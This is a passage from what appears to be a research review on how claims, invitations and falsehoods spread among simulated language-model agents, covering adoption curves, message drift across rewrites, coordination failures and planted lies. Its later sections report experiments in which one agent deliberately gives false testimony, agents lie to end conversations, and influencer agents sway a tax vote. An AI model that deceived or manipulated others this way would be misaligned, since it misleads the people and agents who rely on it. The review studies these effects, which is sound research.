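The long links stop the claim from spreading when agents need two sources, but speed it up when they need one. Its spread also depends on which agents start with it. Under the two-source rule, a claim that starts with agents 1 and 7 in the clustered network doesn't spread, because no other agent is in contact with both.

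A language-model agent's probability of believing a claim rises without a sharp threshold, so clustering should show up as a difference in averages. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested this on a clustered ring of 30 agents with six contacts each, and on networks with the same number of links rewired at random. They used a forecast of 36°C, which spreads only some of the time, because the network can make little difference to a claim that always or never spreads. With 12% of the agents as seeds, an average of 67% ended up believing the forecast on the clustered network and 43% on the random one. Excluding the seeds, the averages were a little over 60% and about 35%.

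The clustered network also had the advantage with Mistral (83% against 65%) and with a claim about commuting times (62% against 48%), but a single pair of runs would not reliably show it. In a randomly chosen pair, with one run from each network, the clustered network would have the larger spread about 68% of the time for the original forecast and about 60% of the time in the other two tests, counting ties as half. Zheng and colleagues mostly saw the opposite, but their five pairs of runs are too few to rule out an effect of this size.

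We can also expect results to differ between experiments, because the worked example suggests that clustering helps information spread when one endorsement is rarely enough and several nearly always are. Li and colleagues' agents didn't know how many friends had shared the story, and their news spread slowest through clusters. Baumann and Starnini's networks have hardly any clustering, so their results don't show whether it helps.

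Two societies with the same adoption curve could also produce quite different counts if undecided agents are asked again more often in one than in the other. Banerjee and Moghaddas' software asked undecided agents again at each of 15 steps, even when nothing around them had changed. An agent with a 5% chance of adopting at each step would have a 54% chance of adopting by the end. Baumann and Starnini asked again only when another contact had shared, so an agent with one sharing contact got one chance to adopt.

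### Why a consensus lasts

In most of these simulations an agent can't give up a claim after adopting it, but Banerjee and Moghaddas ran one experiment in which it could. They used a second prompt to tell an agent that it currently believed the forecast and how many of its peers still believed it, and to ask it to answer MAINTAIN or ABANDON. They then turned a growing share of the agents into permanent believers, from none up to 40%, before reducing that share to none again.

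As the number of permanent believers rose, the belief needed considerable pressure before it took over. When the number was then reduced, every agent kept believing, even with no permanent believers left. The adoption and retention curves explain why. An agent in a full consensus sees all ten peers agreeing, far more than it would have needed to adopt the claim. The agents therefore sustain one another's belief, and the permanent believers are no longer necessary.

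The gap between the upward and downward paths was widest for the least plausible forecast. Its area was 0.067 for 22°C, 0.096 for 35°C and 0.252 for 45°C. If only the permanent believers had held each belief until everyone else adopted it at once, these areas would correspond to takeovers at about 7%, 10% and 30% permanent believers. A Boston forecast of 45°C was thus hard to establish, but once everyone accepted it, it was as durable as the ordinary 22°C forecast.

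The experiment shows that a false belief can persist after its promoters leave. The researchers also conclude that consensus is far harder to remove than to establish, which is a slightly stronger claim than their test supports. They withdrew the support for the belief, but nobody argued against it, offered a competing forecast or cited a temperature reading. The second prompt also reminded agents of what they believed, which may have encouraged them to stick to it.

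Agents that never change their choice can overturn a consensus on which word to use. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two agents at a time each choose one of two words and score points if they match. An agent's choice depended on its last five interactions. The researchers simulated 10,000 agents using choice probabilities previously extracted from four language models, instead of calling the models live. They started with every agent agreed on one word, then made some agents always choose the other, and looked for the smallest share of these agents that converted the population in at least half of 200 runs.

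On the network with the strongest hubs, the median share was 16% when the committed agents were in random positions, 35% when they were the agents with the fewest contacts, and 3% when they were the hubs. So 300 committed hubs could do what took 3,500 of the agents with the fewest contacts. Matching a partner's word is different from believing a forecast, because neither word is true and agents earn points just for agreeing. Still, the result is a reason not to read the previous experiment as proof that agents never change their minds together.

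### Well-placed agents and busy ones

Hubs reach more agents each time they speak, and in many simulations they also speak more often. These two advantages are easy to confuse. In Passaro and colleagues' main setup, the software picks a link at random and lets the agents at both ends interact, so the best-connected group took part in about 12.6 times as many interactions as the least-connected group.

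Hu and colleagues separately varied where the rumours started and how often popular agents posted on their network with hubs. All four rumours spread widely only when they started with the best-connected agents and those agents also posted more often. When popular agents posted more but the rumours started with random agents, the dinosaur rumour reached nearly everyone and the others got little attention. With random starts and equal chances to post, every rumour had limited success. Explaining a high count therefore requires reporting how often a seed agent posted as well as how many contacts it had.

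### The spread of correct answers

When a study plants only falsehoods, researchers can't tell whether agents pass on falsehoods in particular or anything they hear. Jain and colleagues planted correct information by giving 35% of the agents a document containing the correct answer. The rest received documents at random, including incorrect, incomplete and empty ones. Each agent answered questions with three options: the correct answer, a wrong one and "I don't know". Over ten rounds, it read its contacts' previous answers and could revise its own.

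When agents could send each other up to 100 tokens of text, 66% of them ended with the correct answer on questions about recent news, 70% on questions about old novels, and 54% on questions about facts that had changed since the model's training. If the 35% of agents with the right document all kept the correct answer, reach was about 47%, 53% and 29%, respectively.

Those percentages probably overstate transmission. The novels come from Project Gutenberg, which is in most models' training data, so some agents may have already known the answers, and any agent could have guessed correctly. The changed facts are a better test, because an agent that relied on its training would tend to give the outdated answer. They also had the lowest reach, as expected if agents had trouble reconciling the new answers with their training.

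**Model capability.** Networks ended up with more correct answers when their models were larger or more capable. Replacing a random 20% of the agents with GPT-4.1 mini raised the share of correct answers across the whole network. Putting a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in the best-connected positions, instead of one with 3 billion, also helped. A stronger model may answer more questions correctly by itself, recognise a good answer from a contact, or explain its own answer better, and the final count of correct answers doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

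Correct documents helped most when given to influential agents, which were the hubs in a network with hubs, the first agents in a chain, and those near the root of a tree. Giving the documents to agents with little influence barely changed the result.

**Network shape.** Networks with hubs spread correct answers better than random networks did. But when the researchers handed out documents at random, results varied more on networks with hubs than on chains or trees, probably because they depended heavily on which documents the hubs received. Hubs would presumably help wrong answers spread too.

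Longer messages improved the results and, on two of the three sets of questions, made them much less variable. When agents exchanged only their answers, the share of correct answers on the news questions averaged 59% with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points, so the agents often ended up nearly all right or nearly all wrong. With 100-token messages, the standard deviation fell to about 5 points. Agents that exchange only answers can judge them by little except how many others agree, while a sentence or two of explanation also lets them weigh reasons. This counts against designs built on adoption curves, which treat the number of agreeing contacts as the whole of social influence.

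### What follows about cause, and what is missing

These experiments give good evidence that the wording of a claim, the persona, the number of contacts, the shape of the network and the position of the seed can each change how far information spreads. In the best experiments, researchers changed one factor, held the rest fixed and repeated the simulation many times. A town like Smallville can't provide such evidence because the agents' personalities affect where they go, whom they meet and what they say, all at once.

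The same causes may not matter as much outside the experiment. Memory is the most obvious omission. With a 20% chance per exposure, five exposures give a 67% chance only if every decision is independent. An agent that remembers its first answer and sticks to it still has only a 20% chance after all five. A real agent might fall anywhere in between, or above 67% if repeated exposure makes it less likely to refuse.

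Passaro and colleagues' agents had a short memory. A fully mixed population failed to agree for two pairs of words, but agents on some sparse fixed networks reached a consensus for one of those pairs. This required both memory and lasting neighbours, because it depended on neighbours meeting repeatedly and building up related memories.

Agents in all five studies in the table cannot move freely or choose whom to talk to. An agent that can choose, as Isabella could in Smallville, may approach those most likely to agree or keep returning to the same friend. The contact network then depends partly on the information that spreads through it.

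Baumann and Starnini suggest putting such details back one at a time, first personas and then memory, and comparing the predicted spread with the simulated one at each stage. If a prediction that left out memory still matched the spread among agents that had it, memory wouldn't matter much for that kind of spread. Researchers could test movement the same way, by recording who met whom in a town and replaying the news on that fixed record of meetings.

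## Whether the message arrives intact and the agents act on it

In most fixed-network experiments, an agent adopts a claim by making one logged choice, and nothing further depends on it. A party takes more steps, and Park and colleagues list some of the ways Isabella's could have failed: she could have forgotten to invite other agents, they could have forgotten the invitation, or those that remembered it could have decided not to come. Their definition of coordination therefore requires agents to hear about the event, which is all that reach measures, and then to act on it by planning to be in the right place at the right time.

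### From hearing about a party to arriving at the cafe

For an event with a fixed time and place, attendance is a product of four shares:

$$\text{attendance}=\text{heard}\times\text{kept the right details}\times\text{planned to go}\times\text{arrived}.$$

Each share is a proportion of the agents that passed the previous step. If all four shares are 80%, reach is 80% but attendance is 41%.

In Smallville, 12 of the 24 possible guests heard about Isabella's party and 5 of those 12 came, or 21% of all possible guests. Attendance would have risen more if everyone who heard had come (12 guests) than if all 24 had heard and come at the same rate (10 guests).

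Park and colleagues interviewed the seven agents that heard about the party but stayed away. Three cited conflicts, including Rajiv, a painter, who said he was concentrating on an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested in the party, but they had made no plan to attend on the day.

| Step | Agents | Share of the previous number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible guests | 24 | |
| Heard about the party | 12 | 50% |
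| Kept the right time and place | Not measured | |
| Came, or said they were interested | 9 | 75% |
| Came | 5 | 56% |

A busy painter can understand an invitation and still decline it, so the three conflicts are not really failures of coordination. The four agents who expressed interest but didn't attend are more informative. One explanation is that a question about the party retrieves the invitation from an agent's memory, while nothing may have retrieved it when the program planned the agent's day. Another is that an agreeable model expresses interest in any party an interviewer mentions. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations, but a search of the four agents' stored plans might.

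The interviews also don't show how many agents had the details right. Klaus's answer left out the hour but still counted as a "yes". Agents also added details of their own. Isabella knew about Sam's candidacy but told an interviewer that he would make an announcement the next day, which she and Sam had never discussed. Another agent said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*.

Attendance can also be misleading. Some agents might have been at the cafe that afternoon without an invitation. In two of Choi and colleagues' epidemic runs, Isabella postponed the party, so an agent that stayed at home because it knew about the change was better coordinated than one that turned up at the original time.

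In *A Visualized Framework for Event Cooperation with Generative Agents*, Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025) came close to directly testing how much spreading the news matters. They wrote eight events for three to six agents, such as a dinner, a music session and a philosophy lecture. In the basic version, the software notified every participant of the event. In the hard version, it notified only the host, who had to invite the others. GPT-4o ran the agents, and a smaller model graded them from 1 to 10.

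The average grade was 7.44 when everyone knew about the event from the start and 5.08 when only the host did. The grade for being in the right place fell from 8.69 to 4.50, and that for fulfilling one's role from 7.04 to 3.21. Consistency with daily requirements rose slightly, from 7.87 to 8.07, which would fit agents that went about their usual day and missed the event. Tian, Mao and colleagues attribute the drop to failures in both invitation and participation. They don't report how many agents heard about each event when only the host knew at the start, so we can't tell how much each kind of failure contributed.

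### A coffee tasting that nobody attended

An event can also fail because the wrong news spreads. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coffee tasting that an agent named Isabella was to host in her cafe at 3 p.m. on 14 February. The other agents had to find out the details for themselves. Isabella kept to herself and invited no one. Another agent made up false details and passed them on, and nobody came.

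The researchers then trained the model on people's choices about individual steps. Eight software engineers had spent four weeks controlling two or three agents at a time in 30 other events. Whenever an agent had to plan, speak, act or rate a memory, a model generated three options, and the engineer chose the most competent or wrote a better one. This produced 57,239 pairs of accepted and rejected outputs. After training, Isabella spread the news herself, agents that met her passed it on, and most participants attended.

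Gao and colleagues call this case a qualitative complement to their overall results, "not independent statistical evidence", meant to illustrate the mechanism behind them. It can show how an invitation chain breaks and what a working one looks like, but not how often training fixes a broken one.

It also shows that keyword counts can mislead. Before training, a search for "coffee tasting" could have found several agents that had heard of the event but had the wrong details. If that rumour had spread widely, it would have raised the count and made the event more likely to fail.

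The overall results come from ten events kept out of training, with three runs of each. The researchers compared how agents running on one model, Qwen2.5 14B, spent their time before and after training. The share spent on coordinating events rose from 8% to 36%, and the share spent taking part in them rose from 2% to 13%. Misleading interactions fell from 8% to 2%. The distribution of activities also moved closer to that of agents under human control. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much they differ and is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.610 to 0.084.

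The agents spent more time on coordination, and their grades for it also improved. On a five-point scale, the same model's average rose from 1.70 to 2.41 for being in the right place and from 2.07 to 2.62 for acting at the right time. Human-controlled agents scored 3.12 and 3.07. Language models gave all these grades, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are biased to some degree. The human comparison is also a little circular, because annotators' choices were used as both the training data and the standard.

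A smaller experiment tested whether agents miss events because they forget them, by replacing only the part of the program that rates how important each memory is. For Qwen2.5 14B, this raised the grade for being in the right place by 0.07, compared with 0.71 for the full training. Other models improved slightly or got slightly worse. Better ratings evidently aren't enough if the agent still plans badly once it has the right memory.

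### What thirty rewrites do to a news article

One agent invented the false details in the coffee-tasting case, but details can also change gradually as agents retell them. Suppose each telling keeps the hour of a party correct with probability 0.9. A guest that hears from the host then has a 90% chance of getting the right hour, and one that hears through a chain of four tellings has a 66% chance ($0.9^4$), though both count equally toward reach.

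*Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (Maurya, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of drift with ten news articles of 100 to 200 words. In each chain, GPT-4o rewrote an article 30 times, each time working from the previous version and under one of 21 personas, such as a young parent, a medical expert or a religious leader. After every rewrite, a language model acting as auditor checked whether the text still gave the correct answers to ten factual questions about the original.

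A rewrite's score is the number of answers lost, from 0 to 10, and a chain's score is the average over its rewrites. Maurya and colleagues call an average of up to 1 a "factual error", more than 1 and up to 3 a "lie", and anything higher "propaganda". They ran 210 chains in which one persona did all the rewriting and 210 with randomly mixed personas.

| Chains | "Factual error" | "Lie" | "Propaganda" |
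|---|---|---|---|
| Same persona throughout | 47 | 97 | 66 |
| Mixed personas | 13 | 18 | 179 |

These labels go well beyond what the auditor measured. The auditor scores an omitted fact the same as a false one, so a one-sentence summary could be entirely true and still lose eight answers. If later agents kept that summary unchanged, the chain would count as propaganda. The scores are good evidence that information disappears, but they don't show how much of it became false or whether anything in the chain resembled an intention to deceive.

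Losses depended heavily on the persona. Chains of young parents lost an average of 5.48 answers, the most of any persona, while neutral news agencies, investigative journalists and medical experts averaged fewer than 2. Many of the ten worst same-persona chains started with small losses, then got much worse between about the fifth and ninth rewrites and never recovered.

Maurya and colleagues conclude from the mixed chains that varied audiences quickly turn small distortions into serious ones. A simpler explanation is that each agent sees only the previous version, so one careless rewrite can remove a fact for every agent after it. Eight of the 21 personas averaged more than 3 lost answers when working alone. If "at most 2 repetitions" means that a persona could appear no more than twice in a mixed chain, the other 13 could fill only 26 of the 30 places, so at least four rewrites in every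 mixed chain came from those eight.

The article also mattered more than the mixture of personas. The average ranged only from 5.05 to 6.57 across the 21 mixtures, but from 1.19 (education) to 8.07 (technology) across the ten articles. A researcher who planted only the education article would have concluded that agents relay information reliably.

Some of this drift comes from the personas, since an agent playing a sensationalist news agency can be expected to exaggerate. A control described in *The PIMMUR Principles* could show how much a model changes a message when it has been given no reason to. In this control, a chain of 15 agents is told simply to relay the message, with no mention of accuracy. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mostly used chains of translations, found that longer chains distorted texts more. Stricter prompts and a lower temperature, the setting that controls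 how random a model's output is, reduced the distortion.

Lowering sampling randomness may not protect every part of a message. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that changes in how certain a text sounds were not a by-product of random sampling. When text was rewritten repeatedly, these changes sometimes levelled off and sometimes built up in one direction. If "Isabella may hold a party" becomes "Isabella is holding a party", the name, place and date all survive, but the listener is told that a possible party is definite.

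Readers may not notice the losses either. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either original texts or versions that AI had rewritten 100 times. They found the rewritten texts more polished and credible, even though those texts conveyed the facts less well. Asking agents or people whether a message seems trustworthy is therefore a poor substitute for checking it against the original.

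### Which claims survive a discussion

Agents in a group discussion can get the same fact from several others, so a fact that one agent drops isn't necessarily lost. In *Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), five agents running on GPT-4o mini discussed 40 short news items. They saw each item only once, at the start of a discussion. The researchers used language models to split everything the agents wrote into single claims and compare those claims over time.

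Their "survival rate" covers only claims that the agents added, not the original news. A language model scores how fully the agent's next statement preserves each added claim, from 0 to 1, and the survival rate is the average score. Across nine versions of the discussion, it ranged from 0.620 to 0.753. A high survival rate does not guarantee accuracy, because an invented cause or a wrong date can survive as well as a sound inference.

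For a planted seed, the more relevant measure is source retention, the average extent to which each agent's current statement preserves the facts of the original news. It ranged from 0.513, in a discussion format that told agents to share new points equally and protect minority views, to 0.766, in a version of the same format without those instructions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that new details may push the original facts out of a statement of limited length.

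They also measured how long added claims lasted, counting the first appearance as 1 and allowing a maximum of 5. The averages ranged from 1.39 to 1.98, so added claims lasted less than one further step on average. The survival rate of about 0.7 looks better because it gives partial credit, while the measure of length requires a score of at least 0.8. Claims that first appear near the end also lower the average length because they have few steps left.

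A claim can persist along one path without most of the group ever holding it. In four of the five formats, agents could draw on the whole group's contributions. In the fifth, a relay, each agent passed its ideas to the next. With the extra demands removed, claims survived longest in the relay (1.98), but it also had the least overlap between what different agents expressed.

These figures come from one model and five fixed personas. The researchers checked their measure of overlap against human ratings, but not their measures of survival or retention. The agents also had to discuss causes, consequences and responses, which encouraged them to go beyond the news. Agents relaying only an invitation might keep more of it.

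### Full reach without coordination, and coordination without reach

A message can reach every agent intact without any of them acting on it. In a hypothetical town of 100 agents, one has a piano to move, and the job takes four of them. The owner announces this to the other 99, who all remember the time and the address, but nobody comes because each agent expects others to do it. Reach is 100%, but the piano isn't moved. In another run, the owner tells three neighbours, for a reach of 3%, and all three come and help move the piano.

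Experiments have produced less clear-cut versions of both runs. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents, which had to exchange information to find the answer. The best of three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 36.9% of the time on average. Even when every message went to all the agents, its success rate was only about 40%.

The tasks explain only part of this. Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent running on another model, GPT-OSS-120B. Teams of two had success rates 15% to 49% lower than that agent's, and on the harder tasks, teams of 50 had success rates 80% to 100% lower.

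Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often gather enough information but can't combine it. They cite DeepSeek-V3.1's scores on the easiest tasks, which were 88% for partial correctness but only 62% for success. However, partial correctness measures the agents' answers, not the messages they received. An agent may fall just short of the right answer because it is missing one number or because it has every number but makes a mistake.

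Chu and Shen (2026) separated these possibilities in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* by checking what had arrived. One agent held a table of 1,024 entries and another knew which entry they needed. When the final agent received the whole table in compressed form, it still gave the wrong answer in 3 of 25 cases, but it got all 25 right with a larger allowance for reasoning. When the agent that needed the entry asked for it first, all 25 answers were right even with the smaller allowance and a much shorter message, because the final agent did not have to work through the extra information.

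Widespread knowledge can even hinder a good decision. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses tasks in which the facts that every agent knows favour a wrong choice. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town's residents. All four know the same seven facts, including that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. For example, one knows that a dam is about to release water into the river beneath the bridge to West City. Together, the four private facts show that North Hill is the right choice.

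Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The groups kept returning to what everyone already knew and didn't ask what others might know. Every agent held all seven common facts, so counting how many agents held each one would have given a perfect score even to a group that went on to choose the wrong town.

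Other studies describe similar gaps in what agents discuss. *AgentsNet* (2025) reports that some agents settled on a strategy without telling their neighbours, while others agreed on one too late to carry it out. Agents also tended to accept wrong information from their neighbours, though nobody had planted it. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), most messages from both people and language-model agents described the surroundings. The agents announced their plans more often than people did and asked fewer questions. Neither group made many joint commitments.

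A very short message can be enough for agents to coordinate. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) had four agents play a Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is rewarded only if others cooperate too. In groups of four different models, letting each agent send one word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. The agents needed only a sign of what the others would do, not a fact passed through a society.

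Two pairs of related models, however, cooperated 52.2% of the time without any messages. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which two copies of one model each choose an action once, without communicating. Both choose the same action and score 3 and 2 points, whereas they would average 1.2 each if both chose at random in the proportions that game theory prescribes. Copies of a model may match because they reason alike. In a town where every agent runs on one model, the agents could likewise decide independently to go to the same cafe on Valentine's Day.

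### Measures that would support a claim of coordination

A researcher who wants to claim that an announcement coordinated a society would need to add four measures to reach.

| Measure | What to record | Explanation it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Correct details | Share of informed agents that can state the time and place without a hint | A rumour spread under the right name |
| Arrival | Share of those agents that are there on time | Polite interest without a plan |
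| Division of work | Whether different agents do the different jobs the event needs | Copies of one model all making the same choice |
| Success against a no-communication control | Difference from runs in which agents can't pass on the news | Agents that would have come anyway |

Smallville offers some evidence that agents divide work. The day before the party, Isabella gathered materials, and Maria helped decorate the cafe because Isabella had asked her to. Habit is a less likely explanation for Maria's help than for five agents being in a popular cafe.

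For the control, the researcher could leave the party in Isabella's memory but remove it from everything she says to others. This is better than planting nothing, because she still prepares the cafe and waits there. A third set of runs, in which every agent knows the details from the start, would show how many guests the party could attract if the news spread perfectly. The share of the possible improvement that communication achieved is then

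$$\frac{\text{success with communication}-\text{success without it}}{\text{success with full information}-\text{success without communication}}.$$

If two agents came in the silent runs, five in the ordinary runs and eight when everyone knew, communication would have added three agents out of a possible six, or half.

On the three tasks for which Li, Naito and Shirado published the necessary figures, groups of GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% correct before discussion to 23.3% after it. They scored 73.3% when every agent had all the facts, so discussion achieved 31% of the possible improvement. Groups of people went from 12.5% to 38.5% and scored 60.4% with all the facts, so discussion achieved 54% of the possible improvement.

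## What planted falsehoods and advocates show about manipulation

An agent that persuades its neighbours to turn up for a party that doesn't exist has manipulated them, even if they coordinate perfectly. Manipulation capability here means a sender's ability to change what others believe or do by misleading or exploiting them. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) similarly distinguishes rational persuasion, which openly offers arguments and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits the way the other party makes decisions, for example by deceiving it.

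The reach of a false claim depends on more than this ability. Suppose a rumour that the bridge is closed convinces 16 of 20 agents in one town and 4 of 20 in another. The first town may have a better liar, more credulous residents, or a bridge that often closes, or its liar may work in the only shop and so meet more people. In Banerjee and Moghaddas' tests, rewriting the receivers' persona alone produced an even larger difference, so a gap like this can arise without any difference between the senders.

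### Three influencers and a tax vote

The tax experiment in *Project Sid* planted an opinion instead of a fact. Altera put 25 constituents in a Minecraft village whose constitution set a tax of 20% of their possessions. Three influencers lived among them, and either all three supported higher taxes or all three opposed them. A remote election manager ran the vote.

Each simulation lasted 20 minutes, with a tax season every two minutes in which the agents had 20 seconds to put their tax into a community chest. After five minutes, constituents and influencers gave feedback on the constitution, and the election manager turned the feedback into amendments. The constituents voted two minutes later, and the new constitution took effect halfway through the simulation, after five of the ten tax seasons.

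Altera also ran a control in which agents gave feedback but the constitution stayed the same. In a third version, it removed the agents' social, goal and grounding modules. It ran each version four times with pro-tax influencers and four times with anti-tax influencers, for 24 simulations in all.

| Version | Tax paid with anti-tax influencers | Tax paid with pro-tax influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Full architecture, law can change | Fell | Rose |
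| Full architecture, frozen constitution | Stayed level | Stayed level |
| Ablated architecture, law can change | Rose | Rose |

In one anti-tax run, the new law lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. Altera shows the size of the other changes only in charts.

The influencers changed payments by changing the law, which the constituents then obeyed. They evidently didn't talk anyone out of paying. Constituents paid about 20% before the vote, whichever side the influencers were on, and under the frozen constitution they kept paying that share for the rest of the run. Direct evidence of persuasion would be in the feedback and the votes. Altera reports that both leaned heavily towards the influencers' side, but gives no vote counts.

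The published instructions for Thorin, an anti-tax influencer, included a recommended tax rate of around 5–10%, the same range that ended up in the new law. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the figure could have reached the law without passing through any constituent. Influencers also gave feedback, and the election manager was instructed to write amendments that reflected all opinions, so Thorin could have put his number on the ballot by himself. The constituents would then only have had to vote yes. To measure how much his conversations added, Altera could have kept them but left the influencers' feedback out of the amendments.

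The experiment also had no condition without influencers. Payments moved in opposite directions, so the choice of influencers must have mattered, assuming that four runs per condition were enough to rule out chance. But the constituents might have voted for a tax cut even without influencers, in which case only the pro-tax influencers would have had an effect.

Altera concludes from the ablated version that the missing modules are necessary for influence to spread, but removing several at once makes it hard to tell what went wrong. The influencers may have argued badly, the constituents may not have taken in what they heard, or the agents may have stopped managing their possessions well. Tax paid is measured as a share of an agent's inventory, so an agent that gathers less and deposits the same number of items appears to pay more.

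Even with vote counts, this would be a study of influence rather than manipulation. Thorin was instructed to explain the benefits of lower taxes in detail. An agent that hears his reasons, agrees with them and votes accordingly has been persuaded in the same way as a voter in an ordinary political campaign. It would be manipulation if Thorin knew that the village was short of supplies and told the voters that the chests were full. His instructions come close to this, because they have him believe that the economy is flourishing whatever its actual state. But an agent that repeats its own false belief is mistaken rather than deceptive, and Altera doesn't report how often influencers said anything untrue.

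### Agents that didn't spread the rumour

Thorin and the Pastafarian priests both had instructions to recruit. Without such instructions, a false story may not spread. Diamond and Soumya Banerjee simulated how information and misinformation spread among generative agents, and found the agents "robust to (mis)information spread without deliberate encouragement". Their very short paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), gives no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

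The finding also does not show that the agents were hard to fool. A rumour can stop spreading because the agents that hear it reject it, or because they believe it but have no reason to mention it. These explanations lead to opposite predictions about what would happen if an agent in the town had a reason to spread the rumour. Asking each agent that heard the rumour whether it was true would have distinguished between the two explanations.

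Diamond and Banerjee saw agents deceive one another, mostly to get out of conversations. Such lies may reduce the reach of whatever the lying agent knows. Other agents went back to check a rumour or apologised for spreading it. The software also sometimes leaked private information to an agent during an interaction, which the researchers call "contextual eavesdropping". An agent that learned a rumour this way would count towards its reach, even though no other agent had told it the rumour.

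### One false witness among five

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) came closest to directly testing a planted lie. They wrote 120 stories in which someone moves an object several times and each of five agents sees only some of the moves. Together, the agents know enough to work out where the object ends up.

In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry, goes to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and finally back to the pantry. Hannah sees the last two moves and Lucas sees only the last one. Hannah says the turnip is in the pantry in the honest condition, but in the deceptive condition she lies and says it is in the bottle. The rest of the story stays the same, and Lucas tells the truth in both conditions.

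Agents gave a private answer based on what they had seen, then another after reading everyone's testimony, and another after each of three rounds of discussion. They could also answer "unknown". In both conditions, Yan and colleagues excluded the potential deceiver's vote and required three of the remaining four agents to agree for a consensus. Two votes for the pantry and two for the bottle would not be enough.

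Every story ran in both conditions on each of three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, with all five agents on the same model. A majority voted for the true location in 72.50% of honest runs (261 of 360) and 14.17% of deceptive ones (51 of 360). The share of individual votes for the true location also fell, by 50.6 percentage points, so the result doesn't depend on the three-vote threshold. In about half of the 309 deceptive runs that failed, a majority voted for the false location. In the rest, no location won a majority.

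Most of the gap between honest and deceived groups appeared before discussion. After agents read the testimonies, the share of true majorities was about 49 points higher in honest groups, and three rounds of discussion widened the gap to 58. Discussion raised that share by about 11 points in honest groups, while in deceived groups it mainly led uncertain agents to believe in the false location.

The three agents other than Hannah and Lucas (or their equivalents in other stories) referred to both witnesses at similar rates, but their adoption rate was 70.7% for the false testimony and 25.4% for the honest one. Of those who knew of both accounts by the final round, fewer than 45% voted for the truth.

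#### What the liar added after the lie

A deceptive witness harms the group in two ways, by adding a false account and by withholding a true one. Yan and colleagues separated these effects with GPT-5.5 by making the key witness leave before the discussion. When it left without testifying, the other four still reached a true majority in 93 of 120 stories. When it gave false testimony and then left, they did so in only 37. The result was similar when the deceiver stayed and kept arguing, so most of the harm came from the one false statement rather than from skill in defending it.

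The honest agents continued to spread the lie after the deceiver had left. In the last round, 273 of their statements still referred to the false testimony and 197 adopted its answer. These agents did not mean to mislead anyone, so a high count of agents repeating a falsehood can result from a single manipulator and many honest agents who pass the falsehood on.

This experiment comes much closer to showing manipulation than a count of converts does. The sender knows the truth and misleads the others on purpose, and the matched honest runs show that the group would usually have found the right answer. But the researchers supplied the false account in advance, so the results mostly measure how vulnerable the groups are to a coherent lie, and much less how well a model could invent one. Using one model for all five agents also makes the models hard to compare. Grok-4.5 had the largest drop in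 true majorities, 79 points, but its agents may have been more persuasive in the discussion, more easily persuaded, or both.

#### Onlookers with no evidence of their own

Yan and colleagues also added three observers that had seen none of the moves. When the observers only read the discussion, they reached a true majority in 32 stories and a false one in 18, compared with 31 and 51 for the four participants. The observers needed two votes out of three for a majority, so the thresholds aren't quite comparable.

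When the observers could speak, the number of false majorities among all seven agents (now four votes out of seven) fell by 90%, but there were also fewer true majorities. The observers made the groups more cautious without making them better at finding the turnip. If we measure only how far the false claim spread, the observers look like an excellent defence, and they might be one in a setting where a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

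### Whether some agents stay influential

If an agent is good at changing minds, its neighbours should follow it on many subjects, not just in one lucky run. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure this.

Forty-eight agents in a network judged medical statements as correct, incorrect or neither. After each round, an agent read how many of its neighbours had given each answer, and what their social roles were, before judging again. There were ten rounds, 20 statements and 32 networks. In some simulations, every agent ran on the same general model, while in others, some agents ran on versions trained further on subjects such as medicine, chemistry or computer security.

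An agent's outgoing influence is how far its neighbours move in the direction of its own latest change of belief, minus how far randomly chosen agents move in that direction:

$$\text{outgoing influence}=\text{movement of neighbours}-\text{movement of random agents}.$$

The subtraction matters because the whole society may be drifting the same way. If an agent becomes more confident that a drug treats asthma, and its neighbours then move 8 points in the same direction while randomly chosen agents move 6, only 2 of the 8 points can be attributed to the connection.

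Savcisens and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in outgoing influence came from lasting differences between agents, rather than from the statement, the network or chance. For specialist models, the share was 5.75% with randomly assigned roles and 2.95% with roles that matched their specialisms. As expected, societies of identical generalists showed little lasting difference between agents.

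Some agents were consistently more influential than others, but an agent's identity explained only a small part of what happened next. The researchers say this doesn't establish a fixed hierarchy of leaders and followers. It also isn't evidence about eloquence or deceit, because the agents saw only totals and role labels, not messages from each other. An agent counted as influential if its changes of answer tended to precede similar changes nearby. The method would also work in a society where agents exchange real messages. A manipulator that kept a high score there across many claims, networks and neighbours would be more worrying than one that fooled a single town.

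### Testing every sender on every receiver

A simpler way to separate the sender from the receivers is to take them out of the society, pair every sender with every receiver, and count how often the receiver ends up accepting a false claim. With two of each, the results might look like this (the rates are invented):

| | Receiver X | Receiver Y | Sender's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender A | 60% | 20% | 40% |
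| Sender B | 55% | 15% | 35% |
| Receiver's average | 57.5% | 17.5% | |

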